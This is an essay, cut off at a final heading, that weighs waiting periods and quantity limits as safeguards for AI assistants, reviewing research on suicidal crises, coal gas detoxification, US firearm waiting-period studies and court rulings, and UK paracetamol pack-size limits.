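# Waiting periods and deliberate friction as safeguards in AI assistants

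## What deliberate friction is and why a delay might prevent harm

Deliberate friction is anything a lawmaker, seller or designer adds on purpose to make an action slower or harder without forbidding it. Governments have long used it against harms that people do on impulse. Some make gun buyers wait before they collect a weapon, some cap the number of painkillers in a packet, and many let customers cancel a contract they have just signed. The question of friction arises again with AI assistants because they answer in seconds and at any hour. Some design researchers want to bring back small delays in selected places. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), for example, lists timeouts and waiting periods among the ways to protect people from their own impulses.

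In a hypothetical case, a man has a violent quarrel with his brother. At one in the morning, still furious, he asks an AI assistant for information that would help him hurt someone. He doesn't mention the quarrel, and a chemist or a crime novelist might type the same words for ordinary reasons, so the assistant has little evidence of his intent. Answering would give him the information while he still wants to use it, but refusing would also deny it to the chemist and the novelist. By morning he would be appalled at himself. Would it have prevented any harm if the assistant had delayed its answer until then, or required something more of him first?

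### Five forms of friction

A refusal is final, at least with that seller or system, even if the person's state of mind later changes. A waiting period is a fixed delay between asking for something and receiving it. The person gets the same thing later if they still want it, and nobody has to judge their reasons. A quantity limit caps how much a person can obtain at once but lets them ask again. An added step, such as a warning to read or a question about purpose, takes some effort, and anyone who completes it can proceed immediately.

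Staged access means giving more capable or riskier help only after a user has passed further checks, for instance proof of profession. It comes closest to a refusal, since anyone who fails the check gets nothing, but a legitimate user has a way through. The remaining form, a right to cancel, works after the event. A cooling-off period gives a person time to undo a decision already made, which suits purchases better than answers: a buyer can send back a vacuum cleaner, but nobody can hand back a fact they have read. (Legislators and journalists also say "cooling-off period" when they mean a waiting period, which comes before delivery and involves no right to cancel.)

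### Hot states and the chain from urge to harm

Most of these devices rely on people changing their minds. The economist George Loewenstein gave the best-known explanation of why they might. In *Out of Control* (1996), he argued that hunger, pain, craving, fear and anger directly influence behaviour. Such a state raises the value of whatever would relieve it, crowds out other goals and narrows attention to the present. In a hot state, a short period of strong emotion in which people act against their settled preferences, a person may know quite well that an act will have bad consequences and do it anyway.

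Loewenstein later added a prediction error, the "hot-cold empathy gap". Calm people underestimate how much rage would change their behavior, and enraged people tend to expect their current feelings to last. As a result, people see no need for precautions while calm and no reason to wait once angry, so somebody else usually has to add the friction beforehand. The case for any particular delay depends on how long a hot state lasts, which Loewenstein's account does not specify.

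The argument for delay runs in four steps, and each can fail.

1. An urge rises, and the person goes looking for the means. This assumes that they do not have the means already. A delay does nothing about a weapon in the cupboard or an answer saved last month.
2. The delay keeps the means out of reach. This assumes that the person does not know how to talk or click their way past it.
3. The urge fades before the wait ends. The delay has to outlast the hot state, and the waiting must not feed the anger.
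4. The person neither comes back nor finds another route. This assumes that the urge does not return once the wait is over, and that the alternatives are harder to reach, less deadly or less acceptable to that person.

The delay prevents harm only if all four steps hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each step held in half of all cases, an illustrative figure, the delay would prevent one harm in sixteen.

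Substitution means turning to another method, seller or AI system when the first is blocked or delayed. It need not cancel the whole benefit of the block or delay. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* points out that more people survive when they switch from a highly lethal method to a less lethal one. According to *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, how much substitution matters depends on the lethality of the restricted method, the lethality of the one chosen instead, and how strongly the person intends to die.

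### How long a suicidal crisis lasts

The evidence on the third step comes mainly from studies of suicide, where researchers have most closely measured how long the urge lasts. Applying that evidence to rage at another person is an inference.

Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001), in *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 who had survived nearly lethal suicide attempts in Houston, most of them within a week of the attempt. Thirty-six people (24 percent) reported that less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt, and seven of them said it was one second. These fast attempters were less often depressed and less likely to have expected to die than the others, but their injuries were just as severe. Because the study included only people whose attempts had nearly killed them or had used a method that usually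 kills, it cannot show that fast attempts in general are as dangerous as slow ones.

For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 patients in Innsbruck within three days of a suicide attempt. Ten minutes or less passed between the decision and the attempt for 74.4 percent of patients, and between the episode's first suicidal thought and the attempt for 47.6 percent. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for a day or more. Patients whose episode had lasted longer than ten minutes also scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent, which suggests that a short delay would most easily interrupt attempts by the least determined people.

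Whether people obtain the means during this short window matters as much as how long it lasts. *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, a systematic review, describes a study in Colombo in which about 80 percent of those who had bought medication to poison themselves had bought it less than an hour beforehand. In another of the reviewed studies, more than half of the participants had acted within 30 minutes of an argument. A delay at the point of sale would have fallen within those crises, though these findings come only from people who survived.

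Everyone in these studies was looking back, a few days after a traumatic event. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking*, instead surveyed people in real time. For 42 days, 105 adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts answered short surveys on their phones, sometimes every ten minutes for an hour, giving 20,255 responses. Elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. Intent ("to what extent are you actually going to") faded faster than desire. A person's current intent predicted their later intent for two to three hours, while desire predicted later desire for about 20 hours. The estimated durations depended heavily on how often people were surveyed. Spells of severe desire averaged 9.5 hours in surveys spaced hours apart, but 1.4 hours in the ten-minute surveys.

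One estimate from Coppersmith and colleagues complicates the argument for delay. In their statistical model, which sorted answers into low, mild and severe suicidal desire, a period of low desire lasted about 19 hours on average before desire rose again. For people like these participants, whose suicidal thoughts went back years, a one-day wait might outlast one crisis and end during the next. The study did not measure attempts, so nobody can tell from its data which peaks were dangerous.

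### Fast decisions after long thought

Some researchers doubt that these attempts are impulsive. In *Reconsidering the Link Between Impulsivity and Suicidal Behavior*, Anestis, Soberay and colleagues (2014) proposed that suicidal behaviour is "rarely if ever impulsive", because it is too frightening and physically distressing to attempt without forethought. Their meta-analysis found only a small association between an impulsive personality and suicidal behaviour. They also argued that researchers had never adequately measured how impulsive a given attempt was. The Military Suicide Research Consortium's plain-language account of the work, *What Role Does Impulsivity Play in Suicide?*, adds that attempts tended to be less lethal when people had spent less time thinking about them.

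Evidence supports the complaint about measurement. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* reports on 176 people with suicidal thoughts who said that they had never made a plan. When asked further, 114 of them said they had thought of a method and 67 of a place. Simon and colleagues conceded that people in their own sample who decided and acted within five minutes might have worked out long before how they would do it.

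The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different periods of time. A person can think about suicide for years and still go from decision to act in ten minutes, and a delay only has to interrupt those ten minutes. But Anestis and colleagues' argument does weaken the first step in the case for delay. People who have thought about suicide for a long time may have obtained the means well before the final crisis, when they were calm and a wait was no great obstacle. If less premeditated attempts are also less lethal, delay works best on the attempts that people were most likely to survive anyway. Delay would still help, but less than the ten-minute figures suggest.

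### Whether people come back

Follow-up studies provide evidence on the fourth step. In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden traced 515 people who were stopped from attempting suicide at one well-known site in California between 1937 and 1971. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Advocates of means restriction, which tries to prevent harm by making the means of doing it harder to reach, cite this result most often. It refutes the idea that a person who is stopped will inevitably die by suicide later. It is weaker evidence that a delay alone helps, because people who were reached in time may have been more ambivalent than those who weren't, and because they experienced another person's intervention as well as a delay.

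Later reviews covered far more people, though a somewhat different group. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, found 177 papers on people who had come to health services after harming themselves, and estimated that 1.6 percent died by suicide within 12 months, so the great majority did not. That is still roughly a hundred times an ordinary national suicide rate, and most of these people had received at least some medical attention in the meantime.

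Non-fatal repeat self-harm is much more common than suicide, and it often happens soon after the first episode. *Risk of subsequent self-harm, suicide attempts and suicide* is a study of young people after their first hospital-treated episode of self-harm. Within a year, 0.26 percent died by suicide, but 17 percent harmed themselves again, nearly half of them in the first month. A waiting period of a few days would therefore end while the risk was still near its highest.

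### Coal gas and the limits of substitution

The classic test of substitution came about when the British gas industry gradually removed carbon monoxide from the household supply, starting in the late 1950s, for reasons unrelated to suicide. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of suicides at the start of that period and almost none by the end. These figures imply that yearly gas deaths fell by about 2,300, while yearly deaths by all other methods rose by fewer than 300. Clarke and Mayhew, both criminologists, took this as evidence that blocking an opportunity can prevent even deeply motivated acts, including crimes.

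Other researchers found more switching between methods. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) showed that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group along with the carbon monoxide content of the gas, but that suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups markedly. In *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel found this mainly among women and younger men, for whom a rise in overdose deaths partly offset the fall in gas suicides.

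A rise in suicides by other methods does not prove substitution, however, because something else, such as unemployment, may have been increasing suicides. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and non-gas suicides from 1955 to 1980, although they thought the link was complex and largely indirect.

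Other countries also changed their gas. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries. The table gives its figures for eight places. The first column is calculated from the rates listed in the review, and the periods differ between rows.

| Place | Gas as a share of suicides before | Change in gas suicides | Change in suicides by other methods | Change in all suicides |
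|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 43% | −85% | +28% | −33% |
| Scotland | 46% | −95% | +57% | −10% |
| Netherlands | 21% | −97% | +66% | +31% |
| Switzerland | 16% | −52% | −11% | −18% |
| Australia | 13% | −58% | +28% | +17% |
| West Germany | 12% | −97% | +26% | +12% |
| Japan | 8% | −42% | +25% | +20% |
| Belgium | 4% | −87% | +39% | +34% |

(For England and Wales the change in other methods comes from a different analysis than the change in the total, which is why it exceeds the rise that Clarke and Mayhew's counts imply.)

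Substitution cannot explain why total suicides rose in the Dutch, German and Belgian rows while gas deaths nearly disappeared. In the Netherlands, gas suicides fell by about 14 per million people while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million, so even if everyone prevented from using gas had switched methods, more than half of the rise would remain. In Belgium, gas had never caused enough deaths to affect the total much. Clarke and Mayhew concluded in *Crime as Opportunity* that the Dutch and Scottish increases in other methods coincided with the new gas but did not result from it. Lim and colleagues found that changes in other methods followed historical trends across all the poisons they reviewed.

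In Scotland, however, suicides by other methods rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell. Many people may therefore have switched methods, but national totals cannot show who switched and who would have died anyway. The English result is still strong evidence that many people do not look for a second method when a familiar one disappears.

That evidence is about removal, though, and a delay is a weaker measure. The old gas never came back, so nobody could get it by waiting, and households couldn't buy it from another supplier. But a person who faces a delay from one AI assistant can immediately switch to another, or download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are publicly available) and run it on their own computer.

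## Delay before delivery: firearm waiting periods

Firearm waiting periods are a test of delay alone, because a lawful buyer who still wants the gun can collect it when the wait ends. If these laws reduce deaths, some people who could not get a gun at once must have changed their minds, or the moment when they would have used it must have passed.

### How the laws work

In a typical sale, the buyer pays for a handgun and passes a background check, often within minutes, and the dealer then holds the gun for a set number of days. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, put the usual wait at two to seven days. In the Tenth Circuit's *Ortega v. Grisham* (2025), a federal appeal over New Mexico's seven-day wait, a dissenting judge listed current laws that range from three days in Florida and Illinois to 10 in California, 14 in Hawaii and 30 in Minnesota.

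California introduced the first of these laws in 1923 for a different purpose, imposing a one-day wait so that officials could check the buyer. According to the majority in *Ortega*, no state before the 1990s made buyers wait longer than the check required. States therefore often introduced waiting periods and background checks together, and either could have changed the death rate.

Luca and colleagues suggest three ways a wait might prevent violence. The buyer's anger may fade, the opportunity to use the gun may pass, and a person with a temporary bad motive may decide not to buy. As evidence that brief anger can do harm, they cite David Card and Gordon Dahl, who found that domestic violence rises by 10 percent when the local American football team suffers an upset loss. This finding is one of the few measurements of a hot state in violence rather than suicide, although it does not concern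 guns.

### How researchers isolate the effect

States with waiting periods differ from other states in many ways, so comparing their death rates directly reveals little about the laws' effect. Researchers instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a law with the change in places that did not. If gun homicides fall from 6 to 4.5 per 100,000 people in the adopting states and from 6 to 5 elsewhere, the law's estimated effect is a fall of 0.5 per 100,000 (1.5 minus 1).

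Luca and colleagues write this as an equation for each state and year:

ln(death rate) = state effect + year effect + β × wait + γ × background check + controls + error

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. The controls include poverty, income, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. "Wait" is 1 when the state has a waiting period and 0 otherwise, so β measures the law's effect. The main estimate for gun homicide is a β of −0.186, which corresponds to a fall of about 17 percent.

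All this assumes that death rates in the two groups of states would have changed in parallel without the law. The assumption fails if the adopting states also took other measures against violence in the same years, or if their death rates were already moving in a different direction.

The Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act provided a better experiment, because Congress rather than each state chose the timing. From February 1994 the Act required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers and allowed up to five days for the check, until a national instant-check system replaced the wait in November 1998. Some states already had a wait and a check, and others had instant checks and so needed no wait. Luca and colleagues count 19 states that gained a waiting period only because of the Act. A few others, such as Pennsylvania, already had a wait and gained only the check,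 which helps separate the effect of the wait from that of the check.

### The 17 percent estimate for homicide

Luca and colleagues studied every change in state law from 1970 to 2014 and found that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent, or 36 deaths a year in an average state. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 percent, depending on the statistical controls. In the Brady years alone, the reductions were 17 percent for gun homicides and 6 percent for gun suicides. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers did not seem to switch weapons.

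The suicide result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own straight-line trend, which kept them from crediting a law for a decline that had begun decades earlier. With these trends and controls, the fall in gun suicides shrank from 7 percent to about 1 percent, and suicides by other methods rose by about 5 percent, more than offsetting that fall. One version of the Brady analysis also showed a 5 percent rise in suicides by other methods. Both results suggest partial substitution, although other versions showed none.

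The homicide result was more robust, with a fall of about 12 percent after adding trends and controls. Most of the fall came after the laws took effect, as expected if they caused it, although the estimates were already slightly negative in the two years before. The main estimate is imprecise, with a standard error consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 5 to 28 percent. The simplest version of the Brady analysis, which did not account separately for background checks, showed a fall of about 10 percent that could have been due to chance. The effect was also weaker when every state was weighted equally, so large states accounted for much of it.

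A 17 percent effect would also mean that about one gun homicide in six happened only because somebody could get a handgun without waiting a few days. That is a lot to expect of laws that don't affect guns people already own, and the Brady wait did not cover private sellers either. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) found that delays in handgun purchases had no statistically significant effect on homicide. The case that waiting periods prevent rage killings therefore depends heavily on one research team's estimates.

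### Sixteen states coded differently

*Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) found no significant change in homicide or overall suicide rates. The exception was gun suicide among people aged 55 or over, which fell by roughly one death per 100,000.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers decide which states the Act changed. Ludwig and Cook generally counted a state as affected if the Act applied to it. But Tennessee already had a fifteen-day wait, and Alabama and South Dakota already had two-day waits. Idaho introduced instant checks in June 1994, so its Brady wait lasted only about four months. Counting such states as newly affected averages real changes with cases where almost nothing changed, which shrinks the estimate towards zero. Luca and colleagues recoded 16 states and then found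 a significant fall in homicide over the same years.

They document each change with a statute or government report, and their list is the better one for measuring the effect of a wait. Still, a finding that depends on how 16 states are classified is fragile, and later researchers classify them differently again. Luca and colleagues include systems in which a buyer must first obtain a permit, because permits take time. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) counts only explicit waiting periods. The first study therefore classifies Nebraska and North Carolina as having a wait, while the second classifies them as never having had one.

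### Young adults or people over 55?

Most estimates suggest that waiting periods modestly reduce suicide. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues found a fall of 2 to 7 percent in gun suicides, as summarised by Hadah and colleagues. In *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023) argue that the earlier figures are probably too high because of a flaw in the usual method. When states adopt a law in different years, this method sometimes compares a later adopter with an early one, which is misleading if the law's effect in the early state is still growing.

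Donohue and colleagues instead built a separate ten-year comparison around each adoption or repeal between 1987 and 2019, and used only places whose law did not change as controls. They counted permit requirements as delays. Gun suicides among adults fell by 3.3 percent, compared with 7 percent when they applied the older method to similar data. Suicides by other means did not change.

The effect differed by age. Gun suicides fell by 6.1 percent among people aged 21 to 34. The falls of 2.7 percent at ages 35 to 54 and 2.4 percent at 55 and over could have been due to chance. When the researchers estimated the effect for each year of age, it declined from about 9 percent among the youngest adults to zero at around 75. As a check, they compared gun suicides with arrests for drunk driving, which they took as a sign of general risk-taking, and again found a clear fall only among young adults,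 of about 10 percent.

The researchers conclude that young adults are more impulsive about suicide. However, they define an impulsive suicide as one that a delay could prevent, so the conclusion partly restates the result. The uncertainty ranges for the three age groups also overlap. The steady decline across single years of age is better evidence than the difference between any two groups.

Hadah and colleagues report almost the opposite pattern. Using county death records from 1959 to 2019, they compared ten states that adopted a waiting period with thirteen that never had one. Gun suicides fell by 12 percent overall, and the largest reported fall, 40 percent, was among people aged 55 and over. If both studies were right, legislators could not tell whether a waiting period mainly protects younger or older people.

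### Testing the 2026 estimates

The subgroup figures in the 2026 paper are inconsistent with its overall figure. The table gives the reported falls and average rates in gun suicides per 100,000 people per year. The last column comes from a separate analysis of how much each extra day of waiting helps.

| Group | Reported fall | Reported fall, in percent | Average rate, all counties | Average rate, adopting counties | Fall per extra day of waiting |
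|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.92 | 12% | 8.45 | 7.64 | 0.7% |
| Men | 1.5 | 11% | 14.86 | 13.46 | 0.6% |
| Aged 55 and over | 25 | 40% | 24.99 | 18.61 | 22.5% |
| White people | 14.4 | 37% | 16.11 | 12.56 | 25.6% |

Roughly four in five US residents were white over this period, so a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among them would by itself lower the overall rate by about 11.5, more than the entire average rate of 8.45. For the overall fall to be only 0.92, gun suicides among everyone else would have had to rise by more than 50 per 100,000. The figure for older people has the same problem. If they make up a fifth of the population, a fall of 25 among them would lower the overall rate by 5, more than five times the reported overall fall.

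The percentages also do not match the rates. If a fall of 25 is a 40 percent drop, the starting rate must have been about 62, well over twice the average for that age group.

Small counties are a likely cause. In a county with 400 residents over 55, a single gun suicide in that age group makes the year's rate 250 per 100,000, and the rate returns to zero if there are none the next year. Across counties and years, the rates for older people average 25, with a standard deviation of 221. Hadah and colleagues urge caution about both subgroup figures and report that the one for older people is not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but their abstract includes the 40 percent figure without that warning.

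The paper is therefore weak evidence against the age pattern that Donohue and colleagues found. Ludwig and Cook's result is a better reason to keep an open mind about older people, because it came from different methods and its size was believable.

#### Do longer waits work better?

Hadah and colleagues also claim a dose-response relationship, in which each additional day of waiting prevents more deaths. Their estimate for the whole population is 0.7 percent per day, but it is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level and comes from an older statistical method that the paper avoids in its main analysis. The estimates for white people and older people are impossible if extended over a normal waiting period, because five extra days would prevent more gun suicides than occur.

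The paper's model is linear, so each day of waiting has the same estimated benefit, the seventh as much as the first. If the most dangerous part of a crisis passes within hours, as the phone surveys by Coppersmith and colleagues suggest, most of the benefit should come from the first day or two. A linear model cannot show that pattern, so the paper gives legislators little basis for choosing between a three-day wait and a ten-day wait.

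#### What happened after repeal

Eight states in the study repealed a waiting period. Gun suicides then rose by 4.5 percent compared with states that kept theirs, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6 percent. Repeal makes guns easier to get, so any effect on suicides by other methods should have been a decrease, as some people switched to guns. The rise in gun suicides is therefore weaker support for waiting periods than it first appears.

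The most natural explanation is that something else was increasing suicide in the repealing states, such as economic decline or worse access to care, though the study does not identify it. If the rise in suicides by other methods measures that background change, gun suicides rose by less than the background, which leaves no increase to attribute to the repeal. Among people over 55, gun suicides fell by 5.1 percent after repeal.

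Similar doubts apply to the results for adoption. When states introduced waiting periods, suicides by other methods fell among men, older people and white people, and a delay in buying guns would not directly cause that. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that the adopting states may have improved mental health services or passed other laws at the same time, and that their 12 percent estimate could include the effects of those changes. All ten states adopted their laws decades ago, most between the 1960s and 1991, when gun ownership and psychiatric care were also changing in other ways.

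#### Where 3,000 lives a year comes from

The paper states that waiting periods prevent approximately 3,000 deaths a year, but its own estimate implies that existing laws prevent about 1,000. The larger figure appears to come from multiplying the overall fall of 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people by the whole US population of about 330 million, though only about a third of Americans live in states with a waiting period. Waiting periods might prevent 3,000 deaths a year if every state had one.

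Using Donohue and colleagues' 3.3 percent instead lowers the nationwide figure to about 900 deaths prevented a year, even if every state had such a law. That is less than a third of the number in the paper's abstract, but it would still be a large benefit for a rule that denies no lawful buyer a gun. Statistical method does not seem to explain the whole gap, since Hadah and colleagues got similar results from eight methods. The two studies also cover different years and places and define a delay differently.

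### The effect near state borders

A wait works less well if people can easily avoid it. In *Do Gun-Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?*, Arnold and Priestley (2025) estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by about 2 percent. The effect was largest in counties more than 50 miles from a state without a waiting period.

Guns account for about 62 percent of suicides in Hadah and colleagues' data, so if nobody switched methods, a 5 percent fall in gun suicides should reduce total suicides by about 3 percent. A 2 percent fall in total suicides is consistent with some people switching, but it would still mean that most of the prevented gun suicides were not replaced by suicides using other methods.

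The border pattern suggests that some people near a state without a wait got a gun there, which should have been legally difficult. Federal law forbids dealers to sell a handgun directly to a resident of another state, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *Elite Precision Customs v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives* (2026). Buyers have to collect it from a dealer in their own state. But a dealer may sell rifles and shotguns in person to an out-of-state buyer if the sale complies with the law of both states. People near a border may therefore have used private sellers, relatives or illegal sales, or border counties may differ in some way that the study did not account for.

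In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit held the handgun ban unconstitutional. If that ruling stands and other courts follow it, crossing a border will become an easier way round a waiting period, and estimates from the years of the ban may overstate what a single state's law can achieve. (For users of AI assistants the border is always close, since another system is a click away.)

### People who already own a gun

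Because a waiting period cannot affect a gun that is already at home, it should help least where many households own one. In a state-level analysis, Donohue and colleagues found that each additional ten percentage points of household gun ownership reduced the percentage effect of a delay by about two points. Once they accounted for ownership, the differences between age groups were no longer statistically significant, though they pointed in the same direction. Some of young adults' apparent impulsiveness could therefore be due to fewer of them having a gun. However, Donohue and colleagues note that young and old households had similar rates of ownership in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of their data comes from those decades.

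The effect of a waiting period also depends on how soon people use a new gun. *Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert et al., 2020) followed about 26 million adults for up to twelve years. Among new handgun owners, the rate of gun suicide was highest immediately after the first purchase, but 52 percent of gun suicides among owners took place more than a year later.

The early peak suggests that some people buy a handgun in order to kill themselves, and a delay might save them. But California already had a ten-day wait during the study, so the people in the peak either remained suicidal through the wait or became suicidal again after it. An ordinary waiting period could not prevent the deaths more than a year after purchase, because by then the purchase has nothing to do with the crisis. An effect of a few percent is therefore much more plausible than one of 40 percent.

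### Buyers in urgent danger

A fixed wait applies to harmless buyers as well as dangerous ones. It is an inconvenience for most harmless buyers, but it could leave a woman unarmed when her former partner has threatened to kill her this week. This objection became a constitutional argument in *Ortega v. Grisham*.

New Mexico's law took effect in May 2024. It exempted people with a concealed-carry permit, licensed dealers, law enforcement and sales between immediate family members, but made no exception for a buyer in danger. Samuel Ortega, a retired law enforcement officer who already owned several guns, tried to buy a handgun on the first day. He passed the background check immediately and still had to wait a week. He and another buyer, Rebecca Scott, sued.

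In August 2025 two of the three judges on the panel held that the law probably violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. They objected mainly that it covered nearly everybody. Early American laws kept guns from drunk people, who had given some reason for concern, but the waiting period treated every buyer as dangerous and gave ordinary buyers no way to prove otherwise once it began. The judges compared it to making newspapers hold every story for a week. They held that the injury to a constitutional right outweighed New Mexico's evidence that waiting periods save lives, which they did not reject.

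Judge Matheson dissented. In 2024 the same court had upheld Colorado's minimum age of 21 for buying a gun, and he thought that ruling settled the case. A 20-year-old in Colorado also has to wait, possibly for much longer than a week, and can do nothing about it. Matheson added that the plaintiffs had not challenged the trial court's findings of fact on appeal. The trial court had found that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17 percent, the same figure as Luca and colleagues', and that New Mexico's law would save about 37 lives a year. The doubts about the 17 percent estimate therefore also apply to part of the trial court's factual record.

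Matheson also pointed to the exemption for permit holders, who have completed safety training and passed a background check. The exemption works like staged access, letting people who have gone through further checks in advance skip the wait. This answers part of the complaint that the law treats everyone alike, but it does little for someone who has just been threatened, because the state can take up to 30 days after the background check to decide on a permit.

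The court did not measure how often such emergencies happen, and nothing in its account suggests that Ortega or Scott faced one. The homicide studies offer some indirect evidence. Their counts of gun homicides include any victims who were waiting for a gun, so the totals should have risen if waiting periods left many people defenceless. None of the studies described here found such a rise. But homicide totals exclude assaults that people survive, and a larger fall in homicides could mask a small number of deaths among endangered buyers. A narrow exception, for example for people with a protective order, would answer much of the objection while keeping the delay for everyone else.

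In December 2025 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case before all its judges. Judge Federico, joined by Judge Moritz, dissented. He noted that New Mexico had 550 firearm deaths in 2022, more than half of them suicides, and argued that the panel had contradicted the Colorado ruling. He warned that the decision could put Colorado's three-day wait in doubt.

Another appeals court, the First Circuit, soon took the opposite view. In April 2026 it unanimously allowed Maine to enforce its 72-hour wait, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72 Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026). The court reasoned that the law limits only how soon a buyer can acquire a gun after paying for it, and that the Second Amendment does not cover this timing, according to Bloomberg Government's *First Circuit Reverses Temporary Halt on Maine 72-Hour Gun Rule* (2026).

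The Supreme Court has not resolved this disagreement. In October 2026 it declined to hear the challenge to Maine's law, and the three-day wait remains in effect while the case continues in the trial court. Cam Edwards reports in *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law* (2026), an article on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, that New Mexico never asked the Court to review *Ortega*. On 24 November, Edwards reported in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* (2026) that a federal court had halted New Mexico's law.

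## Limits on quantity: paracetamol pack sizes

A quantity limit restricts how much people can buy at once but doesn't make them wait. Under the United Kingdom's limit on paracetamol packs, someone with a headache can buy a pack immediately and come back for more the next day. Researchers have studied this limit for more than two decades, and most of their evidence suggests that it reduced deaths.

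### The 1998 rules and the supply at home

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a safe painkiller in normal use, but an overdose can cause fatal liver damage. From 16 September 1998, UK pharmacies, which had previously faced no limit, could sell packs of at most 32 tablets without a prescription. Other shops had to reduce their largest pack from 24 tablets to 16. The rules also covered aspirin, to keep people from switching to it, and retailers voluntarily agreed to limit how much they sold in a single purchase.

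The main aim of limiting pack sizes was to reduce the supply that people keep at home. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes interviews with 60 patients in Oxford who had survived larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about overdosing, and just over half already had tablets in the house. Thirty-five of the 60 took everything they had available, so the supply often determined the size of the overdose. But 52 of the 58 who answered the question said they would still have taken an overdose if the packs had been smaller. A quantity limit should therefore make overdoses less severe without making them much rarer.

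A later, broader sample from the same hospital included 127 people, most of them aged 12 to 24. In *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024) found that 77 percent had used only tablets already at home. People who had bought tablets for the overdose scored higher on a scale of suicidal intent. They also needed the antidote more often. Among those who had bought at least some of their tablets, 71 percent received it, compared with 43 percent of those who had bought none. Limiting the household supply is therefore relevant to most overdoses, but less relevant to the most dangerous ones.

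A smaller pack can reduce the supply at home even if people take as many tablets as before. A household that finishes one pack before buying the next has, on average, half a pack in the cupboard. According to Hawton, Simkin and colleagues (2004), in *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, the average paracetamol pack shrank from 35 tablets to 24 around the time of the law. On this model, the average household supply would have fallen by about 31 percent. Annual sales meanwhile rose from 520 million tablets to 580 million, so ordinary users evidently did not go without. The model does not apply to households that keep several packs, and the sales figures don't measure how many do.

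### How far deaths fell

In the year after the law took effect, deaths in England and Wales from paracetamol and aspirin-type drugs fell by 22 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 11 to 32 percent), and they stayed lower for the next two years. The 2004 study by Hawton and colleagues also found that admissions to liver units after paracetamol poisoning fell from 349 a year to 230. Ibuprofen overdoses could show whether people switched to a drug the law did not cover. They rose by 27 percent in the second and third years, with little or no effect on deaths.

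Nine years later, three of these researchers, working with a largely new team, published a longer series. Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used an interrupted time series, which compares what followed a law with what the earlier trend predicted. They had 23 quarters of data on deaths before the law and 45 after it, and fitted a line to each period. In simplified form, the model is:

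deaths = starting level + a × time + b × law + c × time since law + error

"Law" is 0 before September 1998 and 1 afterwards. The researchers found a negative b, which means that deaths dropped suddenly when the law began, and a negative c, which means that the trend then became more favourable.

| Outcome, England and Wales | Change per quarter | 95% confidence interval | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
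| Paracetamol deaths (suicide or undetermined intent) | −17 | −25 to −9 | −43% |
| Registrations for a liver transplant | −11 | −20 to −1 | −61% |
| Liver transplants carried out | −3 | −12 to 6 | not significant |

The first row amounts to 765 fewer deaths over eleven and a quarter years, or 990 including accidental poisonings. The number of transplants did not measurably change, but there were so few that a real fall could have gone undetected. The 61 percent figure is often reported for the wrong outcome. The abstract of the chapter by Gunnell and colleagues gives it as a fall in transplants, and *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*, a later paper on Scotland, gives it as a fall in both deaths and transplants.

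The 43 percent estimate assumes that paracetamol deaths, which had been rising before the law, would have kept rising for another decade without it. When Hawton and colleagues assumed no further rise, the estimated fall in deaths shrank to 35 percent and the fall in transplant registrations was no longer significant.

Manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, nine months before the law took effect. When the researchers used that month as the start date instead, deaths were still significantly lower afterwards, but the sudden drop disappeared. A gradual change in packaging would not necessarily cause a sudden drop in deaths. But the drop was one of the main reasons to credit the law, so its dependence on the start date weakens the case.

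### Did other poisonings fall just as much?

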